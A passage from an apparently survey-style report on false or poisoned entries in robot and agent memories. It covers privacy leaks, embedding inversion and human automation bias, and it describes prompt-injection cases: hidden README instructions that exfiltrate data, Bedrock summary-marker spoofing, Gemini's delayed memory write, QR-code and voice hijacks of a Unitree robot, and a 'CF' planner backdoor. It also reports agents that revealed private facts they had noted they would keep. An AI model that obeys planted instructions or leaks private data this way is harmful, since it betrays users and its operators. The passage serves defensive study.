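These rates assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the original image, which is plausible for a medical scan but unlikely for a robot's camera frame. An attacker may not need the image to get information from a robot's memory, though, because ReMEmbR is designed to answer questions about places and times. Without access rules, anyone able to query it could learn about the worker by asking what happened in aisle 7 at 08:15.

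Many commercial assistants keep a separate store for each user. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that this isolation blocks extraction through another user's questions. A fleet that pools its observations loses that protection. Isolation doesn't stop an agent from sending remembered details to outside tools. In simulations, a malicious tool that planted instructions in the agent's memory obtained 47 percent of the records after users triggered it 20 times, and 80 percent with unlimited triggers. This experiment did test a link between integrity and secrecy, but in the opposite direction, since the planted content caused the leak.

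### Injected instructions that send data out

An attacker who can't question a system may still be able to leave text for it to read. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Told Me to Do It*, using a commercial agent that operates a computer and runs on Claude Sonnet 3.7. They collected README files, which explain how to install and use software, from 500 real projects in five programming languages, and added to each file an instruction to send private data to an outsider. A trial succeeded only if the data reached an external server. Each experiment used a random 40 percent of the files, and they averaged the results of three such runs.

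The agent sent the data in up to 85 percent of trials. The agent is supposed to follow the steps in an installation guide, so a harmful step looks like part of the task. In small tests of seven trials each, instructions to upload a file succeeded six or seven times when they were at most two links away from the guide, while instructions to email it succeeded only once or twice. Kao and colleagues suggest that the agent treats email as riskier than other ways of moving the same file.

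Three other agents also tried to follow the planted instructions, but none completed the transfer. One of them, OpenDevin, found the file and issued the right command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Such a network restriction can prevent a leak even when the model follows the planted instructions.

The agent in the main test had access to a terminal, files and the internet, which a robot's question-answering model may not have. The agent's model is also several generations old. The closest equivalent for a robot would be a maintenance guide in its knowledge base, read by a model that can send messages. A robot that speaks could also leak one person's information to whoever is standing nearby. *From bits to atoms* raises the same risk.

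### Text rebuilt from embeddings

Some operators keep embeddings and discard the text, assuming that nobody can read a list of numbers. But a model can learn to reverse the conversion. It first guesses a text from the stolen embedding e. The attacker's software then embeds the guess x̂ₜ and passes everything to a second model, C, which corrects it:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = C(e, φ(x̂ₜ), x̂ₜ),

where φ is the embedding model. If φ(x̂ₜ) is still some way from e, the difference helps C to choose better words.

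In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this method with up to five corrections. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the share of texts in two of those categories that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
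| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. Robot captions are often repetitive too, but Elaasar and Lopes did not test any. Inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose stayed close to the originals in wording and meaning, but they did not count how many names or numbers survived. A reconstruction that changed "aisle 7" to "aisle 1" might score well and still mislead the attacker. The results come from one training run per model, so the ranking could change with repeated runs.

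According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it reviews require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. In the original ReMEmbR, the captions are stored beside the embeddings, so an attacker who copied the store wouldn't need to reconstruct them.

Hiding the embeddings is difficult without making them less useful. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defence that adds noise to distort the meaning they carry. Retrieval relies on the same meaning, so too much noise could make a robot retrieve the wrong entries. Another defence multiplies every embedding by a secret positive number s, but the attacker can remove it by dividing each embedding by its length:

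(s · e) / ‖s · e‖ = e / ‖e‖.

### What Industrial ReMEmbR protects

Yammine and colleagues designed their fleet memory so that raw camera frames never leave the robot. But the robot does upload a compressed copy of each scene, called a latent, which is 300 kilobytes, a twentieth the size of the uncompressed frames.

On 150 frames of warehouse traffic, the reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.7 decibels, a typical error of about 2.6 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. Most of the differences were in fine textures and thin edges. The test repeated each still frame five times, so it doesn't show how well the method reproduces movement, and it didn't measure whether faces remained recognisable. But for a scene that changes slowly, someone with the latent and its decoder has nearly the same picture as someone with the raw frames.

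Privacy therefore depends mainly on removing people before the upload. According to the paper's abstract, the encoding models also detect people and set the image patches that show them to zero, to support compliance with the EU's data protection law. But the conclusion lists hiding people in the robot's temporary memory as future work. Yammine and colleagues give no detection accuracy, so the paper doesn't establish how much protection zeroing the patches provides.

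If the detector misses someone, that person can appear in the reconstruction, and the vision tokens may let a model describe them. Suppose the detector misses a person in a share m of clips. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n clips shows the person is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

Assuming the detector misses a person in 1 percent of clips and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 50 clips is about 40 percent. Real errors would probably cluster, so a worker whose posture or clothing confuses the detector might repeatedly appear unblanked. The remaining protection would be control over who can use the server, which is on the operator's premises. Even successful blanking leaves the time and the robot's position in the entry, and a manager could compare these with a staff rota to work out who was there.

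### Observations used for training

A robot's maker may also take observations off a customer's site to train new models. *From bits to atoms* cites Open X-Embodiment, a collection of real robot recordings from many institutions, as a sign of how valuable such data has become. Once the recordings are on the maker's servers, the customer's access rules no longer determine who sees them.

Sending encoded data instead of video may not prevent privacy leakage. Yammine and colleagues propose training models on a fleet's stored tokens and latents without transferring raw footage, but the latents still contain the scenes. Household recordings raise the same problem over a longer period. *MEMORA* (2026), which builds memories from video that people record in their kitchens, warns that keeping months or years of someone's routines poses a real privacy risk and that others could use such a memory for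 surveillance. Its developers present it as a research system that is not ready for deployment.

### Whether models recognise private content

A robot could avoid some leaks by leaving private details out of its entries, but it would first have to recognise which details are private. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on ImmersedPrivacy, a benchmark of more than 400 scenarios in simulated homes, offices and public places.

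In one task, models had to find a sensitive item, such as a medical record, in a scene with up to 20 objects. When the models saw the scene once from several angles, their performance fell as clutter increased, while people did almost perfectly with the same views. When the models could request closer views, most found about 80 percent of the sensitive items however cluttered the scene was. Much of the difficulty was therefore in seeing the item rather than in recognizing it as private.

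Several models marked harmless objects as sensitive even in closer views, and they made more of these mistakes in cluttered scenes. If a robot used such a model to redact its memory, it could leak any sensitive item the model missed and would lose any harmless fact the model flagged by mistake.

Another task tested whether models respected a request for privacy. A model, acting as a robot, watched someone hide an item and ask it to keep the item private. A second person, unaware of this, then asked the robot to move everything on the desk. The model had to choose only the two acceptable actions out of three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did so in 51 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for random choice, and most models scored below 30 percent. Some of the more capable models chose all three actions, including the one that exposed the item, more than half the time.

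The scenarios were simulated, and the benchmark scored answers and actions, not what a robot would write to its memory. But web agents show a similar gap between recognising a secret and keeping it. *AgentTell* (2026) reports 1,383 sessions in which agents wrote in their notes that they would not share a private fact. They revealed it in 784 of those sessions (57 percent). One agent noted that it would not disclose a user's subscription plan, then revealed the plan by opening its help page.

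### Deletion and completeness

Suppose a worker is kneeling in aisle 7 to repair a rack. If the robot blanks the worker before encoding the clip, a model asked about the aisle may describe it as clear or the blank area as a dark box. Blanking could also make the traffic verdict less accurate, because it would remove the evidence for "a person walking in a warehouse aisle", one of the six phrases that Yammine and colleagues use to define an occupied aisle. They don't report its effect on accuracy. The robots' own navigation should still avoid the worker, but the fleet manager might keep sending robots through the aisle.

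Deleting whole entries can also make a model give a false answer. In the earlier three-entry example, suppose a worker appears in the clip behind "aisle 7 is clear" and asks for its removal, and the operator deletes the entire entry. A search for the two most similar entries would then return the entries about the old blockage and the forklift at the dock. The model would probably answer that aisle 7 is blocked, even though every entry it read was true when the robot recorded it.

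Short retention periods have a similar drawback. Deleting everything each night would protect workers, but it would also erase the records an operator needs to find out, days later, why tasks ran late. If the operator kept entries longer, a deletion request would have to cover the embedding, the tokens, the latent and any copies made for training. As with a backdoor, deleting those copies would not change a model already trained on them.

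## Automation bias in the people who review the system

An operator can have a person approve or reject entries before the fleet relies on them. Suppose the captioning model writes "aisle 7 is blocked by a pallet" about an empty aisle. A reviewer shows automation bias if they see the entry beside its camera frame, assume the model is right and approve it.

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, as when a reviewer busy with other work never opens the frame. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People who supervise robots often work this way. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask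 For Help* (2026), 20 people supervising a Boston Dynamics Spot robot had to follow its progress on a map, respond to its alerts and accept or reject its object detections in the same session.

Accepting an output unchecked can also be reasonable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as trust that matches a machine's reliability. If 99 percent of entries are true and a false one does little harm, a quick approval may be the best use of a reviewer's time. One wrong approval doesn't prove bias either, since the camera frame may have been too dark for anyone to judge. To detect bias, researchers need to know how people handle the same cases without the machine's output, or what they answered before seeing it.

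### Omission and commission in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite having evidence against it.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, measured both in a simple flight simulation with 80 students. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid missed six of the 100 events over eight flights and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

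Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. They still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aid was still useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, though it's unclear from this correlation whether the feeling or the errors came first.

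Both errors could occur when people review a robot's entries. If the software flags doubtful entries, a reviewer may overlook a false one that is unflagged, which would be an error of omission. Approving the entry "aisle 7 is blocked" when the frame shows a clear floor would be an error of commission.

### Checking a machine's claims against the source

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task much like reviewing knowledge base entries. They asked 2,784 people online to check ten emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

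| Error in the figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

People caught most errors they could see by comparing the figure with the table, but missed most errors that required applying a rule. Another figure was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21 percent of people judged it correctly. A warehouse reviewer might likewise notice a wrong aisle number but struggle to judge whether a pallet at the edge of an aisle leaves room for a robot.

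Some of the missed errors reflect the difficulty of the task rather than automation bias. Beck and colleagues can't separate the two because they had no group that worked without suggestions. Their survey of attitudes gives better evidence of bias. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did.

People also accepted more wrong figures when the form required them to enter the right figure after each rejection. But they rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, compared with 66 percent without the requirement). A review screen that asks for a replacement caption with every rejection could similarly encourage approval.

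People can be even worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones when the model has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's suggestions on a set of 122 low-confidence questions adopted 77 percent of the correct suggestions and 61 percent of the incorrect ones.

People may also trust a robot's record over the memory of someone who was there. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants considered a family healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. They tended to follow the robot, and most often explained the conflict by assuming the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many followed it even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. A worker who remembers moving the pallet from aisle 7 might therefore have trouble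 persuading a supervisor who is looking at the stored entry.

Explanations do not reliably help reviewers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made more wrong decisions when they saw wrong AI suggestions, whether the suggestions were bare labels or came with written reasoning or highlighted text. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. A box drawn around the supposed pallet would let a reviewer check the caption at a glance, while a fluent paragraph about the blockage might only make the caption more convincing.

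Attackers could exploit reviewers' automation bias. In the conceptual paper *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) lists human supervisors' understanding among an attacker's possible targets and warns that plausible explanations can take the place of evidence. If a false notice has led a model to write "aisle 7 is closed", the model's explanation will probably cite the same notice.

Time pressure seems to affect the size of errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 percent of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert changed their answer to match the AI's. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 were about 7 percent of all assessments. That share was the same under time pressure,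 but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The study was too small for the planned statistical tests.

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers judging things they had no stake in. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all of which had experts doing tasks from their own field. Staff who know the aisles may therefore catch more false entries than these figures suggest, although the pathologists' results show that expertise doesn't remove the bias.

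### When people reject good advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, they received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0 percent of the time and cadets 3.9 percent, while both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time.

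The percentages seem to include rounds in which there was nothing to reject, so they may not show that excessive distrust was far more common than automation bias. The public completed 3,510 easier rounds, about 45 percent of them with AI advice, or roughly 1,580. The published percentages are out of 1,592, which suggests that they include nearly every round with AI advice, although the paper describes including only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. If so, someone who answered correctly, received advice that agreed and kept their answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

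The same total understates the influence of wrong advice because it includes many rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that, when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. The gap between the groups remains, and the researchers suggest that military training may explain it. They can't confirm this, partly because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

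Information about reliability affected only the cadets. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gives clearer evidence of people rejecting good advice. Participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85 percent accurate. When they had reason to care about their image, the share of recommendations they followed fell by 4.5 percentage points. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25 percent of the time, so their overall score fell by 2.7 points. Reviewers who want to look diligent might likewise reject true entries. If they rejected a true entry such as "aisle 7 is clear", robots would take an unnecessary detour.

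### What approval does to an entry

Suppose that a share f of new entries is false, and that a reviewer approves a share a_T of the true entries and a_F of the false ones. The share of approved entries that are false is

f′ = f · a_F / (f · a_F + (1 − f) · a_T).

Assume that 1 percent of entries are false and that the reviewer approves 98 percent of the true ones and 80 percent of the false ones. For 10,000 entries, the result is:

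| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,702 | 80 | 9,782 |
| Rejected | 198 | 20 | 218 |

Of the 9,782 approved entries, 80 (0.82 percent) are false. The review lowered the false share by less than a fifth, and the reviewer rejected about ten true entries for every false one. To bring the share down to 0.1 percent, the reviewer would have to approve only about one false entry in ten. These rates are assumptions, because none of the experiments above measured people reviewing a robot's entries.

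The 80 false entries now carry the same "verified" mark as the true ones. If the software gives priority to verified entries in retrieval, the false ones gain an advantage over newer observations that nobody has reviewed. A later supervisor who sees the mark may also decide there is no need to open the frame.

Removing an "unverified" label from a claim may affect language models more than adding a "verified" mark, since the monitors in Hu's tests treated unmarked claims much like verified ones.

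An approved entry can also become outdated. A reviewer who compares the 08:15 caption with the 08:15 frame correctly approves "aisle 7 is blocked", but the approval doesn't show whether the aisle is still blocked when someone reads the entry later. If a memory system has already rewritten a hedged remark as a fact, the reviewer can't see that the speaker was unsure.

### Remedies tested on reviewers

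The simplest remedies are instructions and reminders. Skitka tested several in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Telling students they must verify every directive lowered the average to 3.31, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them lowered it to 2.59. Displaying "Verify" with each directive had no measurable effect, nor did having a second person share the monitoring. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

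A briefing takes only a few minutes, but its benefit is limited. If it cut the warehouse reviewer's approval of false entries by the same proportion, from 80 to about 54 percent, 0.55 percent of entries would still be false after review.

An operator can also plant entries known to be false in the review queue to keep reviewers alert. This idea has some support from a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A store in which 99 percent of entries are true would be consistently accurate.

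Direct evidence is less encouraging. Beck and colleagues gave half their participants three wrong suggestions first and the other half three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. This appears to conflict with research described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which shows that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference. The experiment did not test telling reviewers which planted errors they had missed, which an operator could easily do.

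Seeding lets an operator measure a_F instead of guessing it. If a reviewer approves 40 of 50 planted entries, the estimate is 80 percent, give or take about 11 points. People in the emissions study spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven figures, and at that pace reviewing 50 planted entries would take 40 minutes. The operator must also keep the planted entries out of the store.

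In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking factual claims with an AI assistant's help did better when they saw only the evidence and search results, without the assistant's conclusion. This made them significantly more accurate when the hidden conclusion was right and made no reliable difference when it was wrong (2.5 points). Some other forms of help improved accuracy more when the assistant was right but reduced it more when it was wrong, leaving no overall gain.

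For a robot, the evidence would be the camera frame, which the reviewer would see before the caption. The operator would have to keep frames that it might otherwise delete for privacy. Yammine and colleagues' fleet system keeps raw frames on the robot, so a reviewer at the server would see a reconstruction. Checking the frame also won't reveal every false entry. If someone has taped up a false notice that aisle 7 is closed, the frame will show the notice and seem to confirm an entry that says so.

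In a stricter version, reviewers give their own judgement before seeing any AI output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Reviewers can still change a right answer after seeing the output, as the pathologists did. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who had already guessed still moved towards a language model's answer, though less strongly when that answer was wrong. Showing them the model's arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy in the cases the model got wrong, but not overall.

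Independent judgement also takes more work, because a reviewer who describes each frame from scratch repeats the captioning model's job. Answering a narrower question first, such as whether a robot could pass, would take less time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a similar approach, in which people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The model's wrong answers did not sway them in the same way, but on questions the model got wrong, they scored only 1.2 points higher than people without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

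All these methods take time. At 48 seconds per entry, reviewing the 240,000 entries a day that Yammine and colleagues project for 100 robots would take 3,200 hours, or 400 people working full eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 1 percent of them would take four people.

Both complementarity studies focused on items where the model had low confidence. Reviewing only these items saves effort, but people never see the errors the model makes with high confidence. Even on the selected items, people who saw the model's suggestions adopted most of the wrong ones. An operator could instead select entries by their consequences, such as those that would close a route or declare a blocked one clear. A reviewer would then check "aisle 7 is blocked" however confident the model was, but would not check the entry that says the forklift is charging at the dock. These experiments did not test that approach.

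## Failures observed in products and on real hardware

Most of the errors and attacks described so far took place in benchmarks, simulators or systems that researchers had built to study them. The table sorts evidence into four grades, using the example of a false entry that marks aisle 7 as closed.

| Grade | What it would mean for aisle 7 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulated robot avoids the aisle because of the entry | Whether real cameras and buildings would change the result |
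| Test on real hardware | The researchers' own robot avoids a real aisle | Whether a robot that customers can buy would do the same |
| Demonstration against a deployed product | Researchers plant the entry in a fleet system that is on sale | Whether anyone else would try it |
| Use by an attacker, or harm in service | An outsider plants the entry in a customer's fleet, or the fleet suffers from a false entry of any origin | How often it happens |

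The last grade combines attack and harm, which can occur separately. An attack may fail, and a confabulated entry can do harm without an attacker.

A higher grade isn't always more informative about robots. A laboratory test on one robot may be a better guide to what would happen in a warehouse than a failure in a deployed chat assistant, which doesn't control a physical machine. It also matters whether the false content entered a lasting store or affected only one decision.

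### False memories in Gemini

Google's Gemini assistant can save facts about a user and recall them in later conversations. The 2025 blog post *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false facts in his own account.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Instructions hidden in the document made Gemini add to its summary that it should save certain claims about him if he replied "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary ended by asking whether he would like to learn more about Einstein. When he said yes, Gemini saved that he was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and thought the Earth was flat. He then asked Gemini his age, and it answered from the false memory.

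The attack depended on the delay because Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools, including the one that writes to memory, while it is processing untrusted material. Here the write came one turn later, when the latest input was the user's reply, so the model treated the reply as permission. The conditional commands in Dash and colleagues' benchmark work the same way. Because "no" was also a trigger, the write would have gone ahead even if the user had declined the offer.

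The false memories carried over into later sessions, and the post mentions no expiry date. Rehberger could notice them because the planted condition was visible in the summary, Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something, and a settings page listed everything it had stored. When a robot writes entries during a night shift, there may be nobody to read such a notice.

Techzine reports that Google and other chatbot developers restricted changes to long-term memory after Rehberger planted similar false memories in ChatGPT. The delayed write got around Gemini's restriction. Rehberger reported it to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low. The company left open the possibility of a later fix, but the post doesn't record one.

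### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

The Gemini attack required the user to upload a document and then reply. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack in which the victim only had to give an assistant a link. Unit 42 built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for making language-model agents, and let the assistant book trips and read web pages.

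When a session ends, Bedrock has a language model summarise it, stores the summary, and adds it to the agent's standing instructions at the start of each later session. The attacker's web page contained text that was invisible to people and aimed at the summarising model. Bedrock's default template uses markers to show where the conversation starts and ends. The hidden text imitated these markers, so part of it appeared to be outside the conversation, among the developer's instructions. The model copied the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented heading, "validation goal".

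The assistant showed no sign of this during the conversation. When the victim returned several days later to book another trip, it made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the tool it normally used to read web pages.

The default template probably helped the attacker, because it instructs the summarising model to keep every detail of the conversation. That makes sense for travel dates and booking references, but the instruction also applies to a stranger's text.

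Developers can set Bedrock to keep these summaries for up to 365 days, although Unit 42 showed only that the instructions lasted several days. Each user had a separate memory, which limited the attack to one person.

The evidence is weaker than in the Gemini case, where Rehberger attacked an assistant that Google was selling to the public. Unit 42 attacked an agent that it had built itself and that had no customers, and it left Bedrock's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter's protection against prompt attacks would be effective if turned on. Unit 42 agreed that the attack did not exploit a flaw in Bedrock itself and that the built-in protections could stop it, but published no results with them switched on. The article reports no change to the service. It also recommends Palo Alto Networks' own security products, so both Amazon and Palo Alto Networks had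 a commercial interest in how readers understood the problem.

The abstract of *Breaking AI Agents* (2025), a July conference talk, reports that prompt injection could hijack Bedrock agents and make them use tools without authorisation. None of these accounts gives a success rate. A working example shows that an attack is possible, but not how many attempts an attacker would need.

### Companies that plant recommendations

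People outside research have also tried to write to assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence what an assistant remembers. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products.

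The companies typically hid the prompt behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or prefer it in future conversations. With the most aggressive prompts, companies tried to store a complete advertisement, including product features and selling points. Software for adding such buttons is freely available, and its promoters market it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

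These prompts have an advantage over text hidden in a document because the user's click puts the company's words where the user's request would normally go. A safeguard that treats user input as trusted and documents as untrusted would therefore be unlikely to stop them.

Every prompt was meant to have a lasting effect, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the claim or how long it remained stored. Microsoft demonstrated the complete sequence only with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories. The report is therefore evidence that attackers use the technique, if companies promoting themselves count as attackers, but not that it causes harm. Its examples of ruined investors and misled parents are hypothetical.

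Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The protections include filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and a page where users can see and delete what Copilot has stored.

Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined, so the 50 prompts can't be converted into a rate. The real number is probably higher, since the count would have missed a button on a website if nobody had emailed its link. Microsoft was also looking for a particular kind of attack. All the prompts contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and the searches it recommends to other companies look for similar wording. Those searches would miss a plain false statement such as "aisle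 7 is closed for floor repairs".

Similar incentives could affect the maintenance of machines. A spare-parts supplier, for example, might put a link in its repair guide containing an instruction for a fleet's maintenance assistant to remember the supplier's parts as the approved ones. If the assistant stored that claim, it could give technicians biased advice for months without anyone breaking into the system.

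### What researchers have shown on robots

The Gemini and Bedrock attacks changed persistent memories in software, not in robots. The robot demonstrations made machines move or gave researchers control of them, but there is little sign that anything entered a knowledge base.

At the security conference Black Hat USA 2026, a team called BT6 presented attacks on the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Antipov (2026) describes the work in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, an article for a Russian security news site. BT6 controlled the robot with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model and attacked it only through its standard camera and microphone, without needing to steal a password or change the robot's software.

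In one experiment, people spoke near the robot and its microphone passed their words into the model's context. The robot could then switch to more aggressive behaviour. The article doesn't include the phrases they used. In another experiment, the team held up a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. The article's headline describes the robot attacking a person, but the text doesn't mention it touching anyone.

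Antipov doesn't mention any write to lasting memory. BT6 described one type of failure in which the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier. This could look like memory poisoning, but text still in the model's context is enough to cause it. Restarting the robot with an empty context and the QR code out of sight would help tell the two apart. If the robot still behaved aggressively, it would probably have stored something.

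BT6 also found a skill named "attack_people" and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance in the robot's built-in software. The team concluded that certain combinations of assigned roles could also switch off object detection. This makes it less safe to assume that a robot given a false entry such as "aisle 7 is clear" will still see a pallet in the aisle and stop. Obstacle avoidance protects against a false entry only if the model that reads the entry can't disable it.

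The Go2 work belongs mainly in the second grade, tests on real hardware. The robot is a product, but customers may not receive the combination that BT6 attacked. Google offers the newer model to developers, who connect it to robots themselves (*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*), and Antipov doesn't say that Unitree supplies the Go2 with either version.

Qu, Xu and Xiao report in *Skynet Starter Kit* that prompt injection of the AI agent built into Unitree's commercial robots gave them remote control of the robot's computer at the highest privilege level. They also found a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any internet-connected G1, a humanoid model. They don't mention stored knowledge in their summary, but an attacker with highest-privilege access could presumably edit any file on the robot, including its map or notes. Prompt injection could then provide the direct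 write access that many data poisoning experiments assume the attacker already has.

Al Nahian and colleagues' backdoored planner also ran on real hardware. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a wheeled robot that was asked to cut an apple, with the letters "CF" added to the end of the request. The robot fetched the apple and put it on a cutting board beside a plastic hand. It then picked up a plastic knife and brought it down on the hand. The backdoor was in the planning model, so the attack needed no false entry in the robot's knowledge base.

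News reports can overstate such evidence. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* covers the CHAI experiments, none of which involved a self-driving car in traffic.

In the closest example of a real robot acting on a bad entry, the ReMEmbR robot drove to a water fountain instead of a soda machine because of a stored caption about a "silver machine". No attacker was involved. The caption was vague rather than plainly false, and the only harm was a wasted trip.

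### Failures in service

None of these cases involved a robot, drone or vehicle that was doing its normal work for a customer and acted on a confabulated or poisoned entry. That doesn't establish that such failures have never happened. A failure becomes a documented case only if someone notices it, traces it to the entry and publishes the finding. The chance that all three happen can be written as

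d = p_notice · p_trace · p_publish,

where p_trace is the chance that someone traces a failure they have noticed, and p_publish the chance that they then publish it. If n failures have occurred and each has the same independent chance d of becoming public, the probability that none has done so is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

Suppose that operators notice one failure in five, trace one in five of those to an entry and publish one in four of the traced cases. Then d is 0.01, and after 50 failures there is still a 61 percent chance that none has become public. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 300 failures, whereas five would be enough if half of all failures became public. These rates are invented, but when d is small, even a thorough search that finds nothing rules out little.

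The value of d depends on the kind of failure. A robot that hits someone because an entry wrongly listed the aisle as clear will probably cause an investigation, but one that avoids an open aisle only arrives late, and its operator may blame traffic. A lack of published cases would therefore be better evidence about collisions than about unnecessary detours, which are the more likely result of a false "aisle 7 is closed".

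Tracing a failure, such as a detour, to a false entry requires logs of which entries the model retrieved, what those entries contained at the time and what the model inferred from them. The operator may since have deleted the entry, or the software may have merged it with another, as the graph memory of Riva and colleagues does. The fleet system of Yammine and colleagues stores no captions, so a confabulated description is lost unless someone logs the answer.

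Some office software keeps better records. According to Unit 42, Bedrock can log every prompt and response, and a separate feature traces an agent's reasoning and use of tools and memory. An investigator could use these records to find the session where a planted instruction first appeared. Without similar records, an operator could also make the opposite mistake and blame a false entry when a faulty position sensor caused a detour.

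Microsoft based its findings on email traffic it could search, not on complaints from people whose assistants had misled them. A notice taped to a warehouse rack leaves no comparable record once someone takes it down.

The lack of cases could also have a more reassuring explanation, that few machines yet depend on a store that language models write. ReMEmbR and the memories built on it are undeployed research systems. To tell low exposure from poor reporting, someone would need to count the machines in use that have such a store and find out how many log what they retrieve.

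## Safeguards when an entry is written

A false entry is easiest to deal with before the store accepts it, because no decision or later entry depends on it yet. Before a fleet relies on the entry "aisle 7 is closed", for example, the software can authenticate the sender, record where the claim came from and keep the original words or image. It can also quarantine the entry, look for a second source, set an expiry date, and log the entry so that an operator can withdraw it later. The table shows what each control can do about each cause of false entries.

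| Control | Confabulation | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | No effect | No effect if a genuine robot copies the notice | Blocks outsiders, but not a compromised account |
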